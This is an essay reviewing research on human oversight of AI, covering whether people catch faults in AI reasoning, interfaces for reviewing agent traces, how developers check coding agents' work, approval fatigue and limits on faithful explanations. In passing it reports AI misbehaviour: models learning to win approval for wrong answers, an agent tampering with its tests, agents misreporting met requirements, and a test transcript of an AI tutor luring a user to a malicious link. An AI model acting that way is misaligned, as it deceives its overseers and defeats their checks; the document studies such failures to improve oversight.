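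Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how often people notice a planted fault. They showed 800 people from Mechanical Turk one case each. A case consisted of a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Here a "right" verdict is one that matches the label in the collection the cases came from:

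| Fault in the reasoning | Reported an error, all cases | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People noticed about two thirds of the contradictions and inventions but well under half of the missing steps. In Kulesza's terms, they were much better at noticing that an explanation was unsound than that it was incomplete. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the reasoning that six current models produced on their own, affecting 56% to 68% of it.

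People who disliked the verdict were readier to object to the reasoning, but not much better at telling good reasoning from bad. They reported errors in sound reasoning 27% of the time when the verdict was wrong, compared with 4% when it was right. Once these false alarms are subtracted, people caught contradictions and inventions only slightly more often with a wrong verdict, and missing steps slightly less often.

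Tone also affected how often people reported errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, these averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so a confident tone may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections.

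Everyone in this study saw some reasoning, so the study can't show whether people would have judged the verdicts better without any. Some readers may also have filled in a missing step because it seemed too obvious to mention. They would be less likely to do that with a mathematical proof or a change to some code.

### Arguments on both sides

An interface can also show reasons against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, of which four were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

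| Shown with the answer | Approved right answers | Approved wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

(The rates for wrong answers follow from the other two columns.)

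The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures only partly support this. The argument for the answer raised approval of wrong answers, but the full trace raised approval of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2. People who saw the trace made as many correct judgements as people who saw arguments on both sides. The gap between 53% and 47% is only about six judgements, so it could easily be due to chance.

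Whether a trace or a two-sided argument is better may depend on the reader. Palod and colleagues report that traces and summaries were most helpful to people familiar with a problem, while two-sided arguments were most helpful to people who didn't think they could solve it. This resembles the anchoring that Ghai and colleagues found in their income study, where explanations helped people who were good at the task and misled people who were bad at it.

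### Suggested answers on varied tasks

Fact-checking is unusual because a web search can settle many cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also led by Rishub Jain, covers a wider range of work. It uses 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user.

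The researchers picked out the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. They showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and tested the effect on 122 of these questions:

| | Without the suggestions | With the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
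| All | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The gain was significant when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but on average people with the suggestions did no worse on these questions than people without them. People who are right only 19.3% of the time have few right answers to lose by following bad advice. The comparison group may also have had AI help, because the instructions allowed people to use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

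Individual questions give some sign of real over-reliance. On 15 questions, both suggestions were wrong, and the majority was right without them but wrong with them. With about three people per question, some of these reversals will be due to chance. But many of the questions were tedious, such as nested logical expressions, where it is tempting to accept a ready-made answer. Suggestions were most useful when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long story.

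Combining people with the AI also worked less well than it had for fact-checking. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

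The researchers also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people about the parts where the AI was unsure. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The system produced ten questions about topics such as weeds and groundcover, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method gave the wrong final answer for every deception transcript in the test.

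### Making people think before they accept

Jain and colleagues mention earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing its advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried a similar pause with people reviewing an AI's plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting, and for each one they read a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

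Before giving their final feedback, 45 people had to choose a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in it. Another 50 had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group of 59 did both exercises, and the remaining 60 just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest planted faults, and people who answered the what-if questions missed the most. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduces over-reliance, but to show this they would need a significant difference between the assumptions group and the "Proceed" group. The study also had no group that worked without the AI, so strictly speaking it measured false approvals rather than over-reliance.

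A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. It estimates accuracy at 33% for people who looked for assumptions, 52% for people who just clicked and 58% for people who answered the what-if questions. It also estimates that people did better on tasks with a planted fault, whereas in the raw results they did worse. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, this analysis would support their conclusion, but the swap can't be confirmed from the paper.

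In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant who had skimmed a draft didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the task materials. Readers in the study by Park and colleagues usually overlooked this kind of missing premise, so a question about assumptions is worth testing further.

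People rated doing both exercises as the most helpful for giving feedback, but it did not significantly reduce the number of faults they missed, so their ratings would not have identified the best design.

### When reasons are worth showing

Reasons seem safest when people can compare them with something else on the screen. *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, used explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict. People who saw these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. The paper suggests that focusing on evidence may make inconsistencies easier to notice, but warns that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive.

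*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims about data to the steps and results of its analysis. Compared with no explanation, the citations made people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. The paper also describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which clickable sources had the same two benefits for general factual questions.

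The strongest argument for showing reasoning and verdicts too is that most AI answers may be right, and people then accept more of them. In the DeepMind study, people who saw everything except the confidence score were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 79.3% for people who saw only search results and quotes. If people's accuracy in each situation stayed the same while the AI became more reliable, the averages would be:

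| How often the AI is right | People with quotes | People with quotes, reasoning and verdicts | AI's verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict makes them more accurate than showing them quotes once the AI is right about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone is more accurate than people who see its reasoning. So if the person's only role is to improve accuracy, showing them everything is the best choice only in the narrow range between those figures. The true range may be wider, because people would probably do better on easier cases than these figures assume.

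A person may also need to stay involved because someone has to take responsibility for the decision, or because nobody knows how reliable the AI is on this kind of work. If wrongly rejecting a good answer also does more harm than accepting a bad one, the case for showing that person the AI's reasoning and verdicts is stronger. The case is weaker in training, because approving a bad answer rewards the agent's errors.

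In the DeepMind study, the AI checked sentences from another model's answers. An agent that explains its own work and learns from people's approval may become more persuasive, as happened in the study by Wen and colleagues, so the DeepMind results may underestimate the harm.

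## Reviewing the traces of software agents

The people in the DeepMind study judged one sentence at a time, and a relevant quote could often be enough to decide. A software agent may take hundreds of steps to plan a trip or repair a program, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. To find the mistake, someone has to search the agent's trace, which records its steps and any reasoning it wrote.

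### What the interface shows

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent can use a web browser, run code and handle files, has most of the usual elements. Before starting, the agent shows a plan, which the user can edit. While it works, a log lists each action, and a short summary covers each group of actions. The user can watch the browser live beside the log, take control of it or look back through screenshots. The agent asks for approval before it does anything irreversible, such as paying for a ticket. When it finishes, it gives a final answer and summarises how it got there.

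A coding agent's log consists mostly of commands, their results and the agent's comments on them. People also look at test results and the diff, a list of the changed lines. The agent may open a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes into a shared project) and write its description. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work by Watanabe and colleagues that links features of these descriptions to how much reviewers engage and whether the project accepts the change.

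Screenshots, commands and diffs record what happened. The plan, summaries and final answer are the agent's own account, so they give reviewers some of the least direct access to its computation.

### Why length is a problem

The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, a 27-hour task would take almost three hours to review.

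The 27 hours is also the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. If the failures looked finished, someone who accepted every result would approve as many failures as successes. Software can check the answers to METR's tasks, but it can't check much everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had risen sharply since March, but most of the longer tasks still needed a person to notice that something was wrong.

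### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can review Magentic-UI's work. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

They began by watching people use the ordinary interface. Each person gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. People could edit the plan, step in and try again. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

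In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents pay different prices. Only two people noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. In the failed pizza attempt, a participant had asked for two side dishes with the pizza. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

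These counts measure what the person and the agent achieved together. A perfect reviewer might still have ended up with a wrong total, because the agent failed to get resident prices even when people asked for them. The study also had no comparison group. People had to follow three tasks at once, but they expected to use such an agent that way, because it was slow and they wanted to do something else while it ran.

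### A flowchart, citations or a list of requirements

Many participants had found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used them to judge finished tasks. All three displays linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was always available.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation view was a short text about the answer and how the agent had reached it, with underlined phrases that people could click to see the evidence. The requirements view was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For example, to find a train fare for a Friday, the agent must limit its search to Fridays, and to price a museum membership, it might assume that the family brings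 no guests.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% | – |
| Correct judgements when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% | – |
| Average time per task (seconds) | 391 | 390 | 525 | – |
| Average rank for overall preference (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 3.00 |
| Average rank for help with checking | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

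Spotting wrong answers mattered most, and people did this worst with the flowchart. They correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with it, compared with 15 of 23 with the requirements view. But each display had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. People took the longest with the requirements view and went back to the full trace more often. One felt that the context was "very torn apart".

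### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The researchers then built the requirements view into the trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the step and the screenshot that supported it. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it.

Twelve new people each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. People had about five minutes for each and could search the web. The counts below follow from the averages in the paper:

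| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (out of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers approved (out of 24) | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected (out of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when approving a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper reports these differences as Hedges' g, which compares the gap between two averages with how much individual results vary:

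$$g = J \times \frac{\text{new average} - \text{old average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

People who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the ratio is −0.67, which becomes −0.65 after applying $J$, a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. Among people who approved a wrong answer, the effect on confidence was 0.85.

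Accuracy rose slightly, only because people rejected two fewer right answers. They approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the false approval rate stayed at 46%.

The change in confidence could do more harm than you would expect from the averages. With the ordinary trace, people were much less sure of their mistaken approvals than of their correct ones, so a developer could have used low confidence as a warning. This difference disappeared with the new interface, so a confidence slider would not have helped to tell mistaken approvals from correct ones.

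With only 12 participants, these results are all uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have improved accuracy a lot or reduced it. The interval for speed (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, and the one for confidence (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes it. Many participants also redid the task themselves on the web, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

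### Why people missed the errors

In the comparison of the three displays, people who approved a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. A flowchart box labelled "find ticket prices" would look the same whether the agent looked up the aquarium's youth price or made it up.

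A summary saves time by leaving out details, but an error may be in one of them. The full log includes more of these details, but they are hard to find among hundreds of others. The new interface was meant to avoid this trade-off by using the summary as an index to the log. However, the researchers filled in its check marks from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, people saw a green mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence. A working product could have the same problem, or a worse one, because software would have to generate the marks and would make its own mistakes.

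Some wrong results come from the agent's assumptions rather than from a faulty step. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, which shows all prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington. On the aquarium's website, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the user didn't. Each assumption let the agent take the easiest path through the website. Someone who checked every action would find nothing wrong, because the agent's mistake was not asking where the user lived. This may be why people liked the lists of assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors.

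A trace also records only the sources the agent consulted. All 12 people who tried the new interface felt that the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task, but they couldn't easily tell what it had missed. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Readers in Park and colleagues' study had similar trouble with missing steps in an argument.

Finally, people's standards changed as they read. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". Others added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once they saw the list. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed disagreed about what the agent should do, such as use the average or the highest price. These people were entitled to change their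 minds, so they weren't necessarily making mistakes. But if their approvals became training data, a reward model couldn't distinguish results they approved as correct from those they approved as good enough. It would also learn from results that one person accepts and another rejects for good reasons.

### How developers review an agent's code

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents every day. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They wrote standing instructions, worked out a plan with the agent, and set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They also split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately.

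Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. When an agent went wrong, some found it easier to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again than to correct it. Developers did most of their checking at the end, and they found the agent's code harder to check than their own because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. They had to repeat the review after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

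How carefully they read depended on what the code was for. One developer approved every single line, because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. To save time, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- **They judged the plan instead of the work.** If the plan was good, they assumed the agent had followed it. This is the same inference that misled people who used the flowchart.
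- **They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.** Several developers added that this depends on the quality of the tests.
- **They skimmed.** They looked over summaries, file lists or the names of functions for anything odd. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of its own changes.
- **They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects.** One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit".

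Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for a prototype, but developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects do the least checking where they would have the most trouble noticing a mistake. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but this check helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

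Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which kept review manageable. Someone who hands over 27 hours of work at once loses that advantage, unless the agent delivers it in parts that a person can check separately.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a larger survey, in which 69% of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. To check an agent's code, 63% compared the result with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff, 38% relied on automated tests and 12% on another AI tool. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other pull requests.

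These are developers' own reports, and records from software projects are less flattering. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which many pull requests from agents received no human review, and in which people often guided the agent rather than inspecting its code independently. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, people in that analysis went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code written by people. Both findings can be true if many changes get no review and the rest need more rounds. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies of largely the same dataset have reached opposite conclusions about how much effort review takes, depending on which agents and projects they include.

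### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Better displays may not be enough if reviewing agents makes people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is happening. They argue that the volume of material and the constant requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve, and that over time, people who rarely do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

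According to the same argument, reviewers' fatigue can also affect training. A tired person may approve anything with a fluent summary. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success, the agent learns to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even less likely.

For example, suppose an agent is right 60% of the time. Alert evaluators approve 90% of its right results and 20% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 62%. Tired evaluators approve 98% and 70%, which raises the overall rate to 87%. A developer who watched only the approval rate would conclude that the agent had improved.

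Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and don't measure it in any product. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports one part of it, because their models learned to win approval for wrong answers, although fatigue played no role. The evidence for lost skills is more indirect. It comes partly from people who used AI for other work, such as writing essays, and partly from developers' own accounts of boredom, so it doesn't establish that approving an agent's actions makes someone a worse reviewer.

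Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that explanations only help people who still have the attention to read them.

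Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose, but don't test, changes to the job as well as the interface. People could record their own view before they see the agent's, review related actions in batches, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. An organisation could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This would measure the false approval rate directly, much as Solomon and colleagues did by including harmful updates in their experiment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff.

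### Can anything replace reading the trace?

If people can't read everything, they could rely on automated tests, review only selected parts, or have another AI read the trace for them.

Tests are attractive because running them takes none of the reviewer's attention, however long the trace is. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, they could treat the code as a black box. But the developers often let the agent write or run the tests, and an agent with access to the tests can tamper with them, as the Qwen Team found in its own model's runs. Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach would prevent tampering, but the tests would still miss errors that nobody thought to test for. A test of the aquarium total would catch the wrong ticket price only if the person who wrote it had thought about residency.

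People who review only part of a trace need to know where to look. Several people in the aquarium study checked the trace only if something in the final answer seemed unlikely, but an invented youth price can look normal. An interface could instead flag every number the agent estimated. Approval requests similarly direct attention to actions with serious consequences. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that use a computer, in which the choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

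The case for AI reviewers is strongest when the trace already contains evidence of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed long agent runs and found that in 72% of the failed runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure. An AI could search for such contradictions without getting tired. But in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on the evidence. In one system, a coordinating agent often detected that the work was going in circles and made a new plan, but the new plan was still based on the false belief that had caused the loop. The paper also cites reports that a verifier adds little when it has the same information as the agent it checks.

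The 72% figure may make the task look easier than it is. Contradictions are easier to recognise once one knows what went wrong. The figure also covers only failed runs, and if successful runs contain as many apparent contradictions, an AI that reported all of them would mostly raise false alarms.

Automated labels can also misdescribe a trace. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), agents solved maths problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. Often the agent quietly replaced a wrong result with the right one without using the calculator again. The error went no further, but the software for detecting checks recorded that none had taken place. When people reviewed the software's labels, those about checking were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

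AI code reviewers have a mixed record too. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* concludes that they can screen for defects on a large scale. But the code grew larger and more complex when developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than when they adopted suggestions from people.

An AI reviewer might be more useful if it showed a person the contradictory evidence without a verdict, as with the quotes in the DeepMind study. For the aquarium task, it could show the estimated price next to the agent's note that it hadn't found a price. The person would still have to decide whether an estimate was acceptable, but wouldn't have to search the trace for it.

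## Whether an explanation can be both faithful and easy to follow

Reviewers of Magentic-UI's work could read a full trace that was too long to search, or a shorter display such as the flowchart, with which they missed most of the wrong answers. Some researchers think that no interface can fully escape this conflict. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that does well in a complex world follows a complex rule.
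2. A wholly faithful explanation of the agent must be about as long as the shortest full statement of that rule.
3. People can use only short explanations.

If all three claims are true, no explanation that people can use is wholly faithful.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a simple version of the second claim. He treats an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that imitates it. He measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). If the explanation is much simpler than the system, their outputs must differ on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a program that matched the system on every input would compute the same function, so it could not be shorter than the system's shortest program. But the theorem guarantees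 only one mismatch, which an evaluator might never come across.

### The impossibility proof

A proof from May 2026 also takes the agent's performance into account. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, show that an AI can't work in a complex environment, perform well, and also have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They measure these four conditions as follows:

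| Condition | Measure |
|---|---|
| Good performance | Low surprise, $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, where $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the AI gives the desired output $y$ for the input $x$ |
| Complete faithfulness | A fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate the probability of every output from the explanation, to any precision |
| Shortness | The length of the explanation in bits, $\ell$ |
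| Complex environment | $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$ |

Surprise is 0 bits if the AI always gives the desired output and 3 bits if it does so one time in eight. The theorem connects the four measures:

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \ge C(y \mid x) + c$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every AI, input and output. Leaving aside $c$ and the small logarithmic term, the surprise and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of the output.

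The proof makes the explanation part of a program. The interpreter can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every output, and these probabilities are enough to give each output a code. If a line from 0 to 1 is divided into segments as long as the outputs' probabilities, any number inside a segment identifies its output, and a longer segment needs fewer digits. The code for an output is therefore about as long as its surprise. The interpreter, the explanation, the code and a decoder together form a program that produces $y$ from $x$, and this program can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

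Suppose the shortest program that produces the desired output is 10,000 bits long and the AI's surprise is 500 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs about 9,500 bits, or around 1,400 characters of plain text.

### What the proof leaves open

An evaluator could easily read 1,400 characters. In general, $C(y \mid x)$ is never much larger than the output itself, because a program can always just print the output. The theorem therefore can't show that an explanation of one answer has to be much longer than the answer, and for a yes-or-no answer it shows almost nothing. It matters more for an explanation of the whole agent. If we treat a million questions as a single input and their million answers as a single output, an explanation that covers them all may have to be very long.

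The theorem is also weak when the desired output is unpredictable. Many replies to an email may be equally good, so even an ideal AI gives each one a low probability, and its surprise can account for all of the reply's complexity. Suzuki and Wang point out that if one replaces complexity with average unpredictability, the inequality does not limit the explanation's length. The limit matters when a good AI can predict an output that no short program could produce.

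A city's telephone directory is an output of this kind. If an AI can recite it on request, a completely faithful explanation has to contain the directory. The sentence "It recites the directory from memory" might be all an evaluator needs, but it isn't completely faithful, because the interpreter can't work out the numbers from it. It would be enough if the interpreter already contained the directory, which the theorem allows for because $c$ depends on the size of the interpreter. People also know a lot already, so an explanation written for them can leave out much of what a bare computer would need.

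Suzuki and Wang list partly faithful explanations as an open problem. Their proof doesn't show how much faithfulness an explanation must lose to become shorter by a given amount.

### Whether good agents are complex and people need short explanations

No one can verify the first claim, that good agents follow complex rules, by calculation. Suzuki and Wang concede there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment, so they argue from history instead, pointing out that programs wrote poor text until language models became very large. This is reasonable evidence about language, but some agents can do difficult work with a simple rule. A program that tries every possible way to fill a Sudoku grid will solve any puzzle, and one sentence describes it completely.

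That sentence is faithful and easy to understand, but nobody could use it to predict the finished grid, because the search would take too long by hand. Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time, so a program that needs centuries to finish can still count as simple. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on running time to future work.

Their evidence that people need short explanations comes from human reading and memory. A model's weights and code together are a completely faithful explanation of it, but they are too long to be practical to read. A person reading nonstop at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so a small model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, would take about seven years. A long explanation can be easy to understand if it is repetitive, but then a short program could generate it, and the theorem rules out short explanations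 of every kind, including programs.

This shows that people can't read a network's weights, but it doesn't show how short an explanation has to be. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) cites George Miller's 1956 psychology research to support the view that more than nine features are probably too many. But Miller's limit concerned how much people can hold in mind at once, and an evaluator can reread a list of features. In the 2013 recommender study, the people given the fullest explanation generally understood the system best.

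Developers can also simplify the agent instead of the explanation. Suzuki and Wang accept that a weaker model may be simple enough to explain completely. The legibility tax is a similar trade-off, although the gain was easier checking, not faithfulness. Today's models may also be far from any mathematical limit, since multi-listener training made one model's reasoning slightly more faithful and its answers slightly more accurate.

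### A rule with 20 features

Evaluators often want an explanation of one decision, not of the whole agent. Suppose a coding agent decides whether to ask for permission before it runs a command, based on 20 yes-or-no features of the command. A complete table of its decisions would need a line for each of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible cases. But if the agent always asks when a command deletes files, affects a folder outside the project and there is no backup, the other 17 features make no difference in those cases. One true sentence then explains the decision in $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ cases, an eighth of the total.

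*The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) calls a set of features a certificate if every case that matches on those features gets the same answer. The fewer features it fixes, the more cases it covers. Because a certificate doesn't describe the remaining cases, it can be short and true even when the full rule is complicated. Rao likewise finds that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole system.

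Parity is the hard case. Suppose the agent asks for permission when an odd number of 20 yes-or-no features are "yes". Even if an evaluator knows 19 of the features, the last one determines whether the agent asks. A statement that settles a case must therefore mention all 20 features, and it covers only that case. Allowing some errors doesn't help, because a guess based on 19 features is right only half the time.

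However, parity is a weak example for the argument that faithful explanations must be long. "It asks when the number of yeses is odd" is a complete and faithful explanation of the whole rule. Parity defeats explanations that pick out a few important features, but not explanations in general. The real difficulty comes from a rule that has no short description of either kind, such as a table filled in by tossing a coin for each case:

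| Rule | Description of the whole rule | Features needed to settle one case |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about deletions outside the project with no backup, among other cases | Depends on the other cases | 3 for these deletions |
| Parity | One sentence | 20 |
| Coin tosses | About a million bits | Usually about 17 |

A useful agent's behaviour probably follows some patterns, because the agent has to give sensible answers in cases it has never seen. But parts of its behaviour may have no short description, especially where it relies on memorised facts.

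Short certificates can also be hard to find. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) studies this problem for decision trees. No known algorithm can always efficiently distinguish a decision that a few features nearly settle from one where even a much less reliable reason needs almost all the features. With 10,000 features, that could mean distinguishing between 10 and 9,990. This is a worst-case result, and with only 20 features a computer could check every possibility.

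Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid the worst case by accepting two compromises. Their algorithm works for most inputs instead of all, and its explanations can have a small share of exceptions. Allowing exceptions can make an explanation much shorter. They note that a single feature may determine a decision with 1% error when it takes all the features to determine it with none.

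### Leaving detail out and misstating it

If a rule based on one feature predicts an agent's behaviour with 1% error, a sentence stating that rule is true if it includes "in 99% of such cases" and false if it includes "always". Neither version describes the exceptions, but the second wrongly implies that there are none. In Kulesza's terms, the first version is sound but incomplete and the second is unsound.

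Suzuki and Wang's definition of complete faithfulness doesn't distinguish omissions from false statements, because an explanation fails whenever the interpreter can't calculate every probability from it. They recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, which one can do without saying anything false. They also conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will never be completely faithful. This supports rules that tolerate omissions, but not rules that tolerate false statements, since a short explanation can be entirely true.

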